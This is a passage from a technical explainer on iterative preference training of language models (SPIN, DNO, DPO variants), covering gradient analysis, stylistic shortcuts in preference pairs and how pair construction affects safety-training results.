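By the second round, SPIN had passed the 61.31 average of a model trained with ordinary DPO on about 62,000 pairs judged by GPT-4. The researchers interpret the shrinking gains as a sign that the model was reaching its limit. They may be right, but they also cut the learning rate to a fifth for the last two rounds and raised beta from 0.1 to 5 for the last one, and both changes limit how far training moves the model.

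In one of the paper's examples, the starting model was asked how commuters travel in Southampton and invented percentages for cars, public transport, bikes and walking. The dataset's answer began with a disclaimer about having no current data, and after a round of training the model's answer did too. But the model may not have learned this very reliably. Asked a similar question about the economy of Horsham, the model from round 3 gave precise growth rates and attributed them to a PwC report.

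Two later papers, *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) and *SPACE* (2025), argue that SPIN becomes unstable near its stopping point. They say the loss becomes constant once the model's samples are as good as the dataset's, so any policy is optimal. This is true of a pair whose two responses are the same text. If only the distributions match, the loss still has its minimum at the current policy, as the calculation above shows. A milder version of the complaint seems right, because with a finite dataset and no systematic difference left to learn, the model can only fit noise.

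Wang, Sun and colleagues add a third response to each pair, a stored sample from the initial model, and train the current model to prefer its own samples to the stored one. They also drop the reference model, because under SPIN the dataset's responses ended up with higher implicit rewards but lower probabilities than the model's samples. With a quarter of the annotated data, their method matched or beat SFT on the full dataset. *SPACE* keeps two responses but scores the real one and the generated one separately, so the loss no longer depends only on the gap between them.

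### Direct Nash Optimization

SPIN assumes that the other source's responses are always better than the model's own. Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption in *Direct Nash Optimization*, with GPT-4-Turbo as the teacher and Orca-2.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, as the student. The method (DNO) is named after the Nash equilibrium, which here means a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. The theory is about how to reach that policy, but the practical version is a form of iterative DPO.

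For each prompt, GPT-4-Turbo wrote one answer and the student wrote five. GPT-4-Turbo then scored all six side by side on a 6-point scale. A chosen response had to score at least 5, and the rejected one had to score at least 2 points lower, or 1 point lower if the student had written the chosen one. The researchers compared this rule, which allowed the student's answers to be chosen, with two that did not. A SPIN-style rule always preferred GPT-4-Turbo's answer, and a restrictive rule kept only the pairs in which GPT-4-Turbo had also judged its own answer to be better.

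Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, repeated the comparison with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the student and GPT-4o as the teacher. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 after three rounds, with and without length correction. The two studies used different opponents, so win rates can be meaningfully compared only within each study.

| Rule for making pairs | Rosset and colleagues, length-controlled | Rosset and colleagues, raw | Tsai and colleagues, length-controlled | Tsai and colleagues, raw |
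|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.76 | 6.99 | 31.71 | 35.51 |
| Teacher always wins | 16.18 | 16.13 | 35.17 | 41.99 |
| Teacher wins, judge agrees | 21.61 | 19.21 | 37.98 | 38.62 |
| Either can win (DNO) | 22.59 | 24.97 | 43.90 | 41.77 |

Always preferring the teacher's answer, the crudest of the three rules, still improved the student, but it led to the lowest length-controlled score in both studies, probably because the student caught up with the teacher. In the restrictive run of Rosset and colleagues, the student's average score rose from 3.46 in the first round to 5.21 in the third, while the teacher's stayed between 4.8 and 5.0. By then, the rule rejects many student answers that the judge scored higher than the teacher's. In the full DNO run, the number of pairs in which the student beat the teacher grew from 4,200 to 32,400, or 64% of the last round's new pairs, although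 the easier 1-point margin inflates that figure.

It is less clear how much harm remains once a judge removes the wrong labels. In the original study, the restrictive rule recovered 5.4 of the 6.4 length-controlled points between the SPIN-style rule and full DNO. In the replication, it recovered only 2.8 of 8.7. The restrictive rule also leaves much less data (9,900 new pairs in the last round of the original study, compared with about 50,000 for full DNO), so some of the remaining gap may come from less training.

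The replication's evidence is also weaker than the length-controlled scores suggest. On raw win rate, the SPIN-style rule only matched full DNO, which gave the longest answers in the comparison, so the SPIN-style rule's advantage depends on the length correction. GPT-4o was the teacher, the annotator, the opponent and the final judge, and Tsai and colleagues ran each configuration once. They also tried removing the teacher's answers, so that both responses in each pair came from the student. That scored 36.97, between the scores of the two rules that always choose the teacher's answer.

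### Why refreshed samples nearly cancel

SPIN and DNO generate their rejected samples once per round. Pan and colleagues analyse the limiting case, in which the chosen responses stay fixed and the current policy writes a new rejected response for every update. Their Theorem 4.5 says that when beta is small, the DPO gradient is approximately

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\, \nabla_\theta \Big( -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim W}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + \frac{\beta}{2}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \Big)$$

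where $W$ is the source of the chosen responses. The first term in the brackets is the SFT loss on those responses, and the second is a mild pull toward the reference model. Apart from that pull, the rejected responses have disappeared.

To see why, start from the DPO gradient, $-\beta w\,[g_c - g_r]$. With a small beta, the implicit rewards of the two responses hardly differ, so $w$ is close to one half for every pair. The rejected side then contributes the average of $g_r$, the gradient of the log probability, over the policy's own samples. Since $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$, that average is

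$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The probabilities always sum to one, and the gradient of a constant is zero.

In the cat-name example, the model suggests Luna with probability 0.6. When it samples Luna, the downward push lowers Luna's logit by $0.4s$. When it samples any other name, pushing that name down raises Luna's logit by $0.6s$. The average change in Luna's logit is therefore $-0.6 \times 0.4s + 0.4 \times 0.6s = 0$.

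A single rejected sample can still flatten or sharpen the distribution, but over many samples these effects cancel.

The KL term comes from the small variation in $w$. If a sample's log-ratio has risen, its pair gets a slightly larger $w$ and the sample is pushed down slightly harder, which pulls the policy back toward the reference. The same variation also changes the weight on each chosen response, and this effect is of the same order in beta as the KL term. The approximation drops this effect but keeps the KL term, so only the SFT part strictly follows from letting beta become small. The gap between the log-ratios also has to be small. At a beta of 0.1, $w$ drops to 0.27 when the gap reaches 10, and to 0.12 when it reaches 20.

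Pan and colleagues tested the prediction on the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B. They took the best of five responses to each prompt and either continued SFT on them or ran online DPO with them as the chosen side.

| Dataset | Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Starting model | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| Open Assistant 2 | Continued SFT | 18.7 | 60.4 | 71.5 | 46.9 | 78.7 |
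| Open Assistant 2 | Online DPO | 19.0 | 60.6 | 71.8 | 47.5 | 78.6 |
| UltraFeedback | Continued SFT | 35.8 | 61.6 | 74.1 | 57.1 | 79.5 |
| UltraFeedback | Online DPO | 37.6 | 62.0 | 74.5 | 58.0 | 79.7 |

The scores are averages of three runs, and they are close. Online DPO scored higher in nine of the ten comparisons, by at most 1.8 points. Those leads could come from the terms that the approximation drops, or from the learning rate, which was twice as high for SFT. Similar benchmark scores are indirect evidence for a claim about gradients, and comparing the two gradients on the same model would have been a more direct test.

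The equivalence doesn't extend to DPO in general. With the same chosen responses from UltraFeedback and a fixed set of rejected ones, offline DPO scored between 76.0 and 77.4 on IFEval, depending on how good the rejected responses were. All four runs beat online DPO and SFT on IFEval, but three scored at least 2 points below online DPO on AlpacaEval.

### Frozen samples keep pushing

At first sight, SPIN's results contradict the theorem. One more epoch of SFT lowered the average score, while a round of SPIN on data from the same dataset raised it. But SPIN freezes its rejected samples for a whole round, and the cancellation then holds only for the first update. If the frozen samples came from $\pi_t$ and the policy has since moved to $\pi$, the average downward push changes the logit of response $j$ by

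$$\Delta z_j = s\,\big[\pi(j \mid x) - \pi_t(j \mid x)\big]$$

When the samples are frozen, training pushes the probability of each response further in whichever direction it has moved since the samples were written.

Suppose training has moved the probabilities of Luna, Milo and Pip from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the human values of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The push from the chosen names now averages zero. If the model writes new rejected names for every update, their push averages zero too. With beta at 0.1, training then settles at about 0.51, 0.30 and 0.19, slightly short of the human values because of the pull toward the reference. With frozen samples, Luna is still the rejected name 60% of the time, although the model now writes it only 50% of the time, so Luna's logit keeps falling and Pip's keeps rising. The policy passes the human distribution and moves toward the optimum for fixed sources, which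 gives Pip more than 99%.

In a language model, the frozen samples contain patterns that the model has already stopped producing, and every further epoch makes those patterns even less likely. The squeezing effect should also be strongest in this case, because the samples were on-policy when the model generated them but have since become unlikely.

SPIN repeats this process every round. If each round ran to its optimum, the formula for fixed sources implies that it would multiply the difference between the dataset's log probabilities and the model's by $1 - 1/\beta$. With beta at 0.1, that factor is −9, so the model would overshoot and end up nine times as far away. With beta at 5, the value SPIN used in its last round, the factor is 0.8 and the model would approach the dataset steadily. Repeated rounds would converge only if beta is above 0.5. SPIN presumably works with a beta of 0.1 because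 real training stops far short of the optimum.

Experiments with DNO give mixed evidence on whether training on old samples hurts performance. Rosset and colleagues pooled the pairs from all three rounds and trained the initial model on them at once, so most of the rejected samples came from models other than the one being trained. The resulting model had a length-controlled win rate of 18.58%, compared with 22.59% for training round by round. On MT-Bench, a smaller test of 80 questions, the pooled version scored higher, at 7.70 compared with 7.48.

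DNO also carries forward some old pairs, up to 30% of those from the previous round and 15% of those from the round before. When Tsai and colleagues left them out, the length-controlled win rate was 35.00, compared with 44.92 in a matched run that kept them. They suggest that without the old pairs the model returns to behaviour that earlier rounds had penalized, though they didn't check its answers for this. The old pairs include many in which the student's response won, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of old rejected samples, but it does count against the idea that fresher data is always better.

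### Penalizing the reference model's favourite answer

Sun (2026), in *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization*, keeps ordinary preference pairs and adds a third response that always loses. It is the reference model's greedy answer $y_g$, the one it gives by taking the most likely token at every step. The reference model writes this answer once, before training, so it is a frozen sample. In the version that worked best, the loss is

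$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} + \lambda\, \max\!\big(0,\ \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)\big)\, P(y_g)$$

The penalty $P$ grows with the average log probability per token of the greedy answer. It is multiplied by a gate, which training treats as a constant. The gate is zero when the policy assigns a higher probability to the chosen response than to the rejected one, and otherwise it grows with the gap between them.

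On AlpacaEval 2.0, the penalty raised the length-controlled win rate from 41.8% under DPO to 46.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and from 66.9% to 78.2% for Gemma-2-9B-it. The best of the other DPO variants in the comparison reached 44.0% for Llama and 74.9% for Gemma. The penalty's results are the best from a search over settings that Sun ranked by the same AlpacaEval score, so they are somewhat optimistic. For Llama, the fifth-best setting scored 43.5%, below the 44.0% of the best other variant.

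The form of the penalty also affects the score. A version that compares the greedy answer with the reference model scored 43.9% with Llama, and one that penalizes each token's probability directly scored 41.4%, slightly worse than plain DPO. The best-scoring version weakens its penalty as the greedy answer becomes less likely. With the best settings for Llama, it pushes down an answer with an average log-probability of −3 per token less than a fifth as strongly as one averaging −0.3.

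The gate is crude because it compares raw log probabilities and ignores the reference model. The earlier pair ended at −78 for the chosen response and −65 for the rejected one. DPO counts that pair as correctly ordered, but the gate is still open, with a weight of 13. A chosen response can hold the gate open indefinitely just by being long. The method also doesn't check that the greedy answer is worse than the chosen one. Sun leaves for future work the questions of when a greedy answer deserves a penalty and how the method affects reasoning, factual accuracy and safety.

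### Lost skills, longer answers and diversity

The largest measured loss of skill is in school mathematics. When Rosset and colleagues re-implemented SPIN for the DNO study, Orca-2.5's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 63.5% to 44.8% in three rounds, while its scores on five other benchmarks rose. In the original SPIN experiments, GSM8K accuracy rose by 12 points. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Orca-2.5 started with much more mathematical skill to lose, and most of the training runs in the DNO study used a learning rate 100 times as high as the one in SPIN's first rounds.

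Full DNO also lowered GSM8K, to 54.2%, even though the student won many of its pairs. Always labeling the student's response as the loser can therefore explain only part of the damage, and some of that part may come from wrong labels.

Some of the loss in other abilities comes from the chosen responses. In the experiment on Theorem 4.5, online DPO on Open Assistant 2 lowered IFEval by 2.5 points and MMLU by 1.5, but continued SFT, which has no rejected responses, lowered them by 2.8 and 1.7. Imitating the chosen responses was enough to cause the loss. Imitation may also explain why human-written refusals weakened the Index developers' model in other areas.

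None of these experiments measured fluency directly, but several recorded length. In the replication of DNO, Llama's answers on AlpacaEval grew from an average of 2,237 characters to 3,207 under the SPIN-style rule and 4,802 under the restrictive one. GPT-4o's answers to the training prompts were shorter than Llama's, so simply imitating GPT-4o should have made Llama's answers shorter. The growth looks more like overshoot than imitation. In the examples from Chen, Deng and colleagues, however, answers from later rounds of SPIN were usually more concise and closer to the dataset's.

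The evidence is weakest on diversity. Tsai and colleagues say they didn't measure how varied the student's samples were, and the other experiments reported benchmark scores instead. In theory, training with refreshed samples should leave the model about as varied as the source of the chosen responses. With frozen samples and a small beta, long enough training should make it less varied than either source.

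## Can the model learn who wrote a response instead of which is better?

When one source always supplies the chosen response, that source's writing habits predict the label. Suppose GPT-4o's answers are always chosen over the model's own, and GPT-4o uses more bullet points. DPO can then reduce its loss by making bulleted text more likely, even if the answers get no better.

### How style predicts the label

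Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how much a single habit gives away. Suppose the chosen source uses bullet points with probability $p_c$ and the rejected source with probability $p_r$, and the two write independently. Someone who sees only the bullet points, and tosses a coin when both responses or neither have them, can pick out the chosen response with probability

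$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.3, the guess is right 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two sources doesn't change this. An average over all prompts can also hide the problem. If the chosen source uses headings in 90% of mathematics answers and 10% of other answers, and the rejected source does the reverse, headings predict the label 90% of the time within each group but may not predict it at all overall.

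DPO then exaggerates the habit. In the bullet-point example, the odds that a response uses bullet points are 4 for the chosen source and 0.43 for the rejected one, a ratio of 9.3. If bullet points are independent of the rest of the response, the formula for fixed sources multiplies the reference model's odds by $9.3^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, this factor is about five billion, so the optimal policy would use bullet points practically every time, though real training doesn't reach that policy.

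Language models have many such habits. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to tell which of five chat models had written a text, and it was right 97.1% of the time. Shuffling the words hardly reduced its accuracy. But when one model wrote all the texts using different sampling methods, a classifier could tell two methods apart at most 60% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. If both responses in a pair are sampled from the policy, their authorship can't indicate which one was chosen.

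### Seven ways to build safety pairs

In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how the source of the pairs affects safety training in six models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They first trained each model with SFT on 50,000 general and 50,000 safety examples, then ran three epochs of DPO with beta at 0.1. The DPO runs all used the same 10,000 prompts from the SafeRLHF dataset, but the pairs were built in seven ways.

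In testing, each model responded to 100 harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark. GPT-4o rated the harmfulness of each response from 1 to 5. The attack success rate is the percentage of responses rated 5, so a lower rate means a safer model.

| Chosen / rejected response | What decides the label | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Qwen2.5-7B | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset's preferred response / model's own | Fixed rule | 64% | 56% | 68% | 56.5% |
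| GPT-4o's / model's own | Fixed rule | 56% | 52% | 66% | 53.8% |
| A larger model's / model's own | Fixed rule | 50% | 62% | 68% | 54.8% |
| Both from a pool of the six models | Reward model | 26% | 17% | 40% | 28.3% |
| Both from a pool of eleven models | Reward model | 30% | 5% | 39% | 22.2% |
| Dataset's original pairs | Human labels | 27% | 25% | 41% | 25.7% |
| Both the model's own | Reward model | 16% | 3% | 29% | 14.3% |

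Training on the model's own samples gave the lowest attack success rate for all six models. But the largest gap was between the three methods that always rejected the model's own response, which averaged 54–57%, and the four that judged each pair, which averaged 14–28%. The dataset's original pairs came from other models, yet they led to less than half the attack success of those three methods, so off-policy text alone doesn't explain the poor results.

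In separate runs on UltraFeedback prompts, each model's average over five general benchmarks varied by no more than two points between methods. These benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, so they would hardly register a change in how a model writes. Some individual scores differed more than the averages. With GPT-4o's answers as the chosen side, Mistral-7B-v0.3 scored 37% on MMLU, compared with 47% when it trained on the original pairs, but it gained 11 points on TruthfulQA.

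### Signs of a shortcut

When each pair contained one GPT-4o answer and one of the model's own, the DPO loss fell almost to zero within a few steps. When both responses came from the model, the loss fell slowly and stayed much higher. Wang and colleagues also trained a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features of a text, to separate chosen from rejected responses. It gave nearly all of GPT-4o's answers scores close to 1 and nearly all of the model's own scores close to 0. The scores of chosen and rejected responses overlapped much more when both came from the model.

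The researchers conclude that the models learned superficial features of GPT-4o's writing instead of safety. The evidence fits that explanation but doesn't establish it. A rapid fall in the loss shows that the two responses in each pair are easy to tell apart, which would also be true if GPT-4o's answers were much safer.

Training statistics can also look good while behaviour stays the same when both responses come from the same source. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three failed attempts to make a Portuguese-language model refuse harmful requests with DPO, one of them using pairs the model had generated itself. The developers warn that DPO can fit its training pairs perfectly without changing what the model does, and they attribute the failures to a small dataset and the model's strong tendency to comply.

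Across the models and datasets, attack success was lowest when chosen and rejected responses were moderately easy to separate. Responses that are almost impossible to separate may not differ usefully in safety, or their labels may be inconsistent. High separability can come from the safety difference the model is meant to learn as well as from style, since a clear refusal and a harmful answer should be fairly easy to separate.

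### Removing one cue at a time

Wang and colleagues looked for the feature responsible in data that paired the dataset's preferred responses with the model's own. The attack success rate for these pairs was 51%.

| Change to the pairs | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| Match the average length of chosen and rejected responses | 49% |
| Remove stray markers and list symbols | 60% |
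| Keep only pairs with equal relevance scores from GPT-4 | 53% |

None of the changes solved the problem. With 100 test prompts, the margin of error on a rate near 50% is about 10 points, so the results rule out a large improvement but not a modest one. The researchers also tested each control separately, which left the other cues in place. In Sun and colleagues' classification experiments, asking four models for short answers reduced the classifier's accuracy only from 96.3% to 93.0%, and asking for plain text reduced it to 91.4%. Accuracy stayed above 90% even after another model reworded the answers.

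It therefore remains unclear which cue the models used, or whether a stylistic cue caused the safety failure. This test also did not use the pairs with the strongest evidence of a shortcut, which included GPT-4o's answers.

### Source or wrong labels?

The fixed rules changed both where the chosen responses came from and how the labels were assigned. After safety SFT, the models presumably wrote some good refusals, and labeling those as rejected may have taught the models to refuse less, even without any stylistic cue. When a reward model instead picked the best and worst of several samples, the pairs probably differed more clearly in safety.

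Wang and colleagues describe a variant in which a reward model selects between GPT-4o's answer and one from the model being trained. Results from this variant would help separate these explanations, but they report none. They also don't report attack success rates from before DPO, so it's unclear whether the fixed rules made the models less safe or just failed to make them safer.

A second measure, based on keywords in the answers, supports only part of the ranking. The fixed rules still did worse than the model's own pairs in 17 of 18 comparisons, but on this measure the pool of eleven models matched or beat the model's own pairs for all six models. The evidence against always rejecting the model's response is therefore stronger than the evidence for using only its own samples. In the experiment by Razin and colleagues, using only a model's own samples made models refuse less.

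Huang and Goyal (2025) come closer to isolating the labelling rule in *DCRM*. For each UltraFeedback prompt, they paired a response from Gemma-2-9B-IT with one from the weaker Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. They used these pairs to make two datasets that differed only in their labels. In the first, a reward model chose the winner, which was Gemma's response about 70% of the time. In the second, Gemma's response always won. The table shows the results of training LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on each dataset.

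| Training data | AlpacaEval, raw win rate | Arena-Hard, win rate | GSM8K, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 10.43% | 8.90% | 23.28% |
| Reward model decides | 11.51% | 10.55% | 22.16% |
| Gemma always wins | 8.99% | 6.68% | 18.62% |

When Gemma always won, the trained model copied Gemma's style. Half of the ten tokens whose frequency rose most were emoji tokens, and most of the others formatted text as bold or as lists. GPT-4o-mini compared answers from before and after training and named the three most prominent differences in each case. About 29% of the differences were desirable when the reward model had decided the labels, but only 19% when Gemma always won. For the training pairs, the figures were much closer, at 40% and 36%. It makes sense that style had more influence than quality, because Gemma's style was always on the winning side, while its quality advantage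 was less consistent.

With Gemma-2B-IT and a different pair of sources, the fixed rule reduced the length-controlled win rate from 22.4% to 16.8% but raised the raw win rate from 15.0% to 16.2%.

In a smaller experiment, Huang and Goyal used human solutions to GSM8K problems as the chosen responses and LLaMA-2-7B-Chat's own solutions as the rejected ones. The model's accuracy fell from 23.9% to 18.2%. The human solutions contained more digits than the model's, and the trained model also wrote more digits, often in repetitive and nonsensical calculations.

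### Shortcuts with correct labels

A model can learn a shortcut even when every label is correct. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) trained three models to choose between two products, always labelling the one that better met the customer's request as correct. They attached a made-up shop name to the better product in 80% of the 5,000 training pairs. When later choosing between equally good products, the models picked the one from that shop 70–75% of the time. Models trained with the name on the better product in only half of the pairs picked that shop's product 49–51% of the time.

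*Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar result for multiple-choice questions. Researchers trained Qwen3-8B with DPO on 8,000 questions in which a note in the prompt always marked the right answer. When they then moved the mark to a wrong answer, the model scored that answer highest 62% of the time with beta at 0.1 and 81% with beta at 0.05. The formula for fixed sources also predicts a stronger shortcut when beta is smaller.

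Both experiments used an explicit label in the prompt as the cue. They show that a model trained with DPO can learn a reliable cue alongside a correct lesson, but they don't show how strongly it learns an author's style.

### Shortcuts in fully off-policy data

The model can learn this shortcut even when neither response is its own. Curci and colleagues studied off-policy pairs in which the chosen response always came from a larger model and the rejected one from a smaller model. The Olmo 3 pairs described earlier are of this kind and make up half of that model's DPO data, according to *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026).

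The researchers compared such pairs with an existing dataset in which a judge had ranked answers from many models. Training OLMo2-1B-SFT on the judged dataset raised its average over four benchmarks by 4.8 points. Training on responses from fixed pairs of models lowered it by 0.1 points on average, even though the model learned to separate the chosen and rejected responses more accurately. On GSM8K answers from two pairs of models, a classifier that saw only formatting features scored a random chosen response above a random rejected one with a probability (AUROC) of 83% for one pair and 100% for the other.

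These results conflict with *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which reported strong gains from labelling pairs by model size alone. This may be because some pairs of models differ more in quality, relative to style, than others. When Curci and colleagues used nine source models without adding a judge, average scores improved over the fixed pairs for three of the four models they trained, but the gains were well below those from the judged dataset. Curci and colleagues didn't remove the stylistic cues directly, so the evidence that style caused the difference is indirect.

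### Reducing the irrelevant differences

Another approach keeps the stronger model on the chosen side but has it edit the weaker model's response. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and GPT-4-turbo. The table shows the average change over 18 epochs on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers.

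| Chosen / rejected response | Training | Change, June 2024 version | Change, August 2024 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo's new answer / model's own | DPO | −6.9 | −4.4 |
| GPT-4-turbo's new answer / none | SFT | +0.5 | +2.7 |
| GPT-4-turbo's edit / model's own | DPO | −1.7 | +2.8 |
| Both the model's own, judged by GPT-4-turbo | DPO | +0.6 | +2.7 |

The SFT results show that GPT-4-turbo's new answers were useful to imitate. DPO did harm only when it contrasted them with the model's own answers. Having GPT-4-turbo edit the model's answers instead of writing new ones removed most of that harm, even though every chosen response still came from GPT-4-turbo and every rejected one from the model. So when the source perfectly predicts the label, training does less damage if the two responses differ in fewer irrelevant ways.

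Judged pairs can contain stylistic cues too. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models slightly favour text from the language model they were built on. Judges also often prefer longer answers, so length remains a cue even when both responses come from the same model. LLM-jp-4's preference pairs consist of the model's own samples, and its technical report (2026) describes discarding safety pairs if one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other.

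## What happens when the model's own samples always win?

A developer can also reverse the pairs and always choose the model's own sample over text from elsewhere. The chosen response is then no better than what the model already writes, so any improvement has to come from the contrast with something worse. This approach is attractive because bad text is easy to produce.

Researchers have taken the rejected response from several places. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* paired Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers with those of the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Negating Negatives*, used harmful responses from PKU-SafeRLHF, a static dataset with human safety labels, and had the model write the chosen side. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, took many of their rejected responses from an earlier version of the model. For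 models that read images, Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, describe older pipelines that insert false details into an answer or distort the image. An answer that fits a distorted image may be one the model would hardly ever give for the real image.

### Why the chosen side can't gain on average

Suppose the chosen responses are random samples from the reference model, and no judge selects among them. The average of the log-ratio $h(y)$ over such samples is

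$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[h(y)\big] = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) \le 0$$

The sum is the negative KL divergence, so the average is zero before training and negative once the policy differs from the reference model. No policy can raise the average log-probability of the reference model's samples, because the reference probabilities already fit them as well as possible.

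DPO still needs a gap between the two log-ratios, so the rejected side has to fall further than the chosen side. In the cat-name example, when the model's suggestion always wins and beta is 1, the optimal policy gives Luna, Milo and Pip probabilities of 0.67, 0.28 and 0.05. Luna's probability rises, but the average log-ratio falls on both sides, to −0.03 for the model's original suggestions (chosen) and −0.12 for the human ones (rejected).

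The identity comes from Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, who used it to explain why chosen responses lose probability during DPO. They state it for the next token in a given context, and summing over positions gives the version for whole responses. They write in a section heading that likelihoods "should decrease", but acknowledge in the text that the identity concerns the average over all samples from the reference model, so it doesn't force the likelihood of the chosen responses in particular to fall.

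Rafailov and colleagues then consider the common practice of running SFT on the chosen responses first and using the result as the reference model. Because this makes the chosen responses resemble samples from the reference model, Rafailov and colleagues conclude that the log-ratios of those responses must go down. Results from training Pythia-2.8B to summarize Reddit posts were consistent with this. With SFT first, the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses both fell while the gap between them grew. Without it, the average implicit reward showed little trend, and the rewards of the chosen responses stayed above zero.

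"Must" is too strong, because SFT never reproduces the chosen source exactly. For chosen responses from any source $W$, adding and subtracting $\log W$ inside the average gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim W}\big[h(y)\big] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(W \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(W \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

The chosen responses can gain at most the first term, which measures how badly the reference model fits their source. This term is large for an off-policy source, but SFT removes most of it before DPO starts. It is zero for the model's own unfiltered samples.

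### Memorized samples and selected samples

The limit applies to fresh samples, but a large model can memorize its finite training set. Training can raise a stored response's log probability from −200 to −150, and the response will still take up almost none of the total probability. Thousands of stored samples can become more likely at once in this way, while new samples from the same reference model become less likely on average. A rising log-ratio on the training pairs is therefore weak evidence of learning, and developers should measure it on samples outside the training set.

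Selection changes the conclusion more fundamentally, because the chosen source is no longer the reference model. Suppose the model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts and only correct attempts can be chosen. The room for gain is then $\log 10$, or 2.3, which is what it takes for correct answers to become ten times as common. If a judge instead picks the best of $n$ samples and no scores tie, the room is at most

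$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For the best of seven, this is 1.09, or about a threefold increase in the probability of a whole response. DPO commonly produces gaps of 10 or more between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses. Even with careful selection, most of that gap has to come from making the rejected response less probable, unless the model is memorizing.

### What unlikely text can teach

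If the model would hardly ever write the rejected response, making that response even less likely can reduce the loss without any change that users would notice. For example, lowering its probability from $10^{-20}$ to $10^{-25}$ reduces its log-ratio by 11.5. With beta at 0.1 and the chosen response unchanged, the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.27. Pushing down unlikely text also causes the squeezing effect, which moves probability to whatever text was already most likely under the model.

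The push away from the rejected text can still be useful if it generalizes to mistakes the model does make, which depends on how much the text resembles those mistakes. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, criticize methods that insert made-up objects into correct image descriptions, because the errors aren't the model's own. In their tests on the AMBER benchmark, 34.7% of descriptions from the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5-7B contained hallucinations. Two such methods, POVID and HALVA, reduced the rate only to 34.3% and 32.2%. RLAIF-V, which draws both responses from the model, reduced it to 16.2%. The methods also differ in their data and judges, so the source of the errors may not explain the whole difference.

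More generally, the formula for fixed sources implies that when the model's own samples always win, training adds more of whatever distinguishes the model from the rejected source, ten times over when beta is 0.1. If the rejected source differs from the model only in being less selective, training sharpens the model. For example, rejecting names drawn uniformly at random, with beta at 1, moves the model's probabilities for Luna, Milo and Pip from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02.

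Training can also smooth the policy instead of sharpening it. In synthetic tests, Won and colleagues drew the chosen responses from the reference model and varied the rejected source to make the target either sharper or smoother. A smoother target requires a rejected source more peaked than the model. Rejecting names drawn with probabilities of 0.75, 0.22 and 0.03, again with beta at 1, flattens the policy to about 0.40, 0.34 and 0.26. But text from other sources and text with inserted errors tend to be spread over responses the model rarely writes, so sharpening is more likely in practice.

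*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* gives an example of DPO pushing a model far past the small difference between chosen and rejected responses. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct used an average of 5.9 bold section headings per response. Training it with DPO to prefer responses with three headings over responses with two raised the average to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. Training it with SFT on the three-heading responses instead lowered the average to 4.4. When both responses in each pair had three headings, DPO left the average almost unchanged at 6.1.

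Overall quality changed much less in the paper's test with the models' own answers. In that test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a related 3B model answered 50,000 prompts using greedy decoding.

| Training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Average over eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 63.9 |
| SFT on its own answers | 62.7 |
| DPO, own answers over the 3B model's | 64.3 |
| DPO, the 3B model's answers over its own | 63.2 |

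A gain of 0.4 points could be chance, though the order of the rows fits the theory. IFEval rose from 78.2 to 80.0, while the reasoning benchmark BBH fell from 72.7 to 71.4. Greedy answers aren't random samples, so the KL limit doesn't apply to them directly. They are close to the model's most likely responses, and raising their probability sharpens the model's distribution regardless of which responses are rejected.

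### Own samples as an anchor

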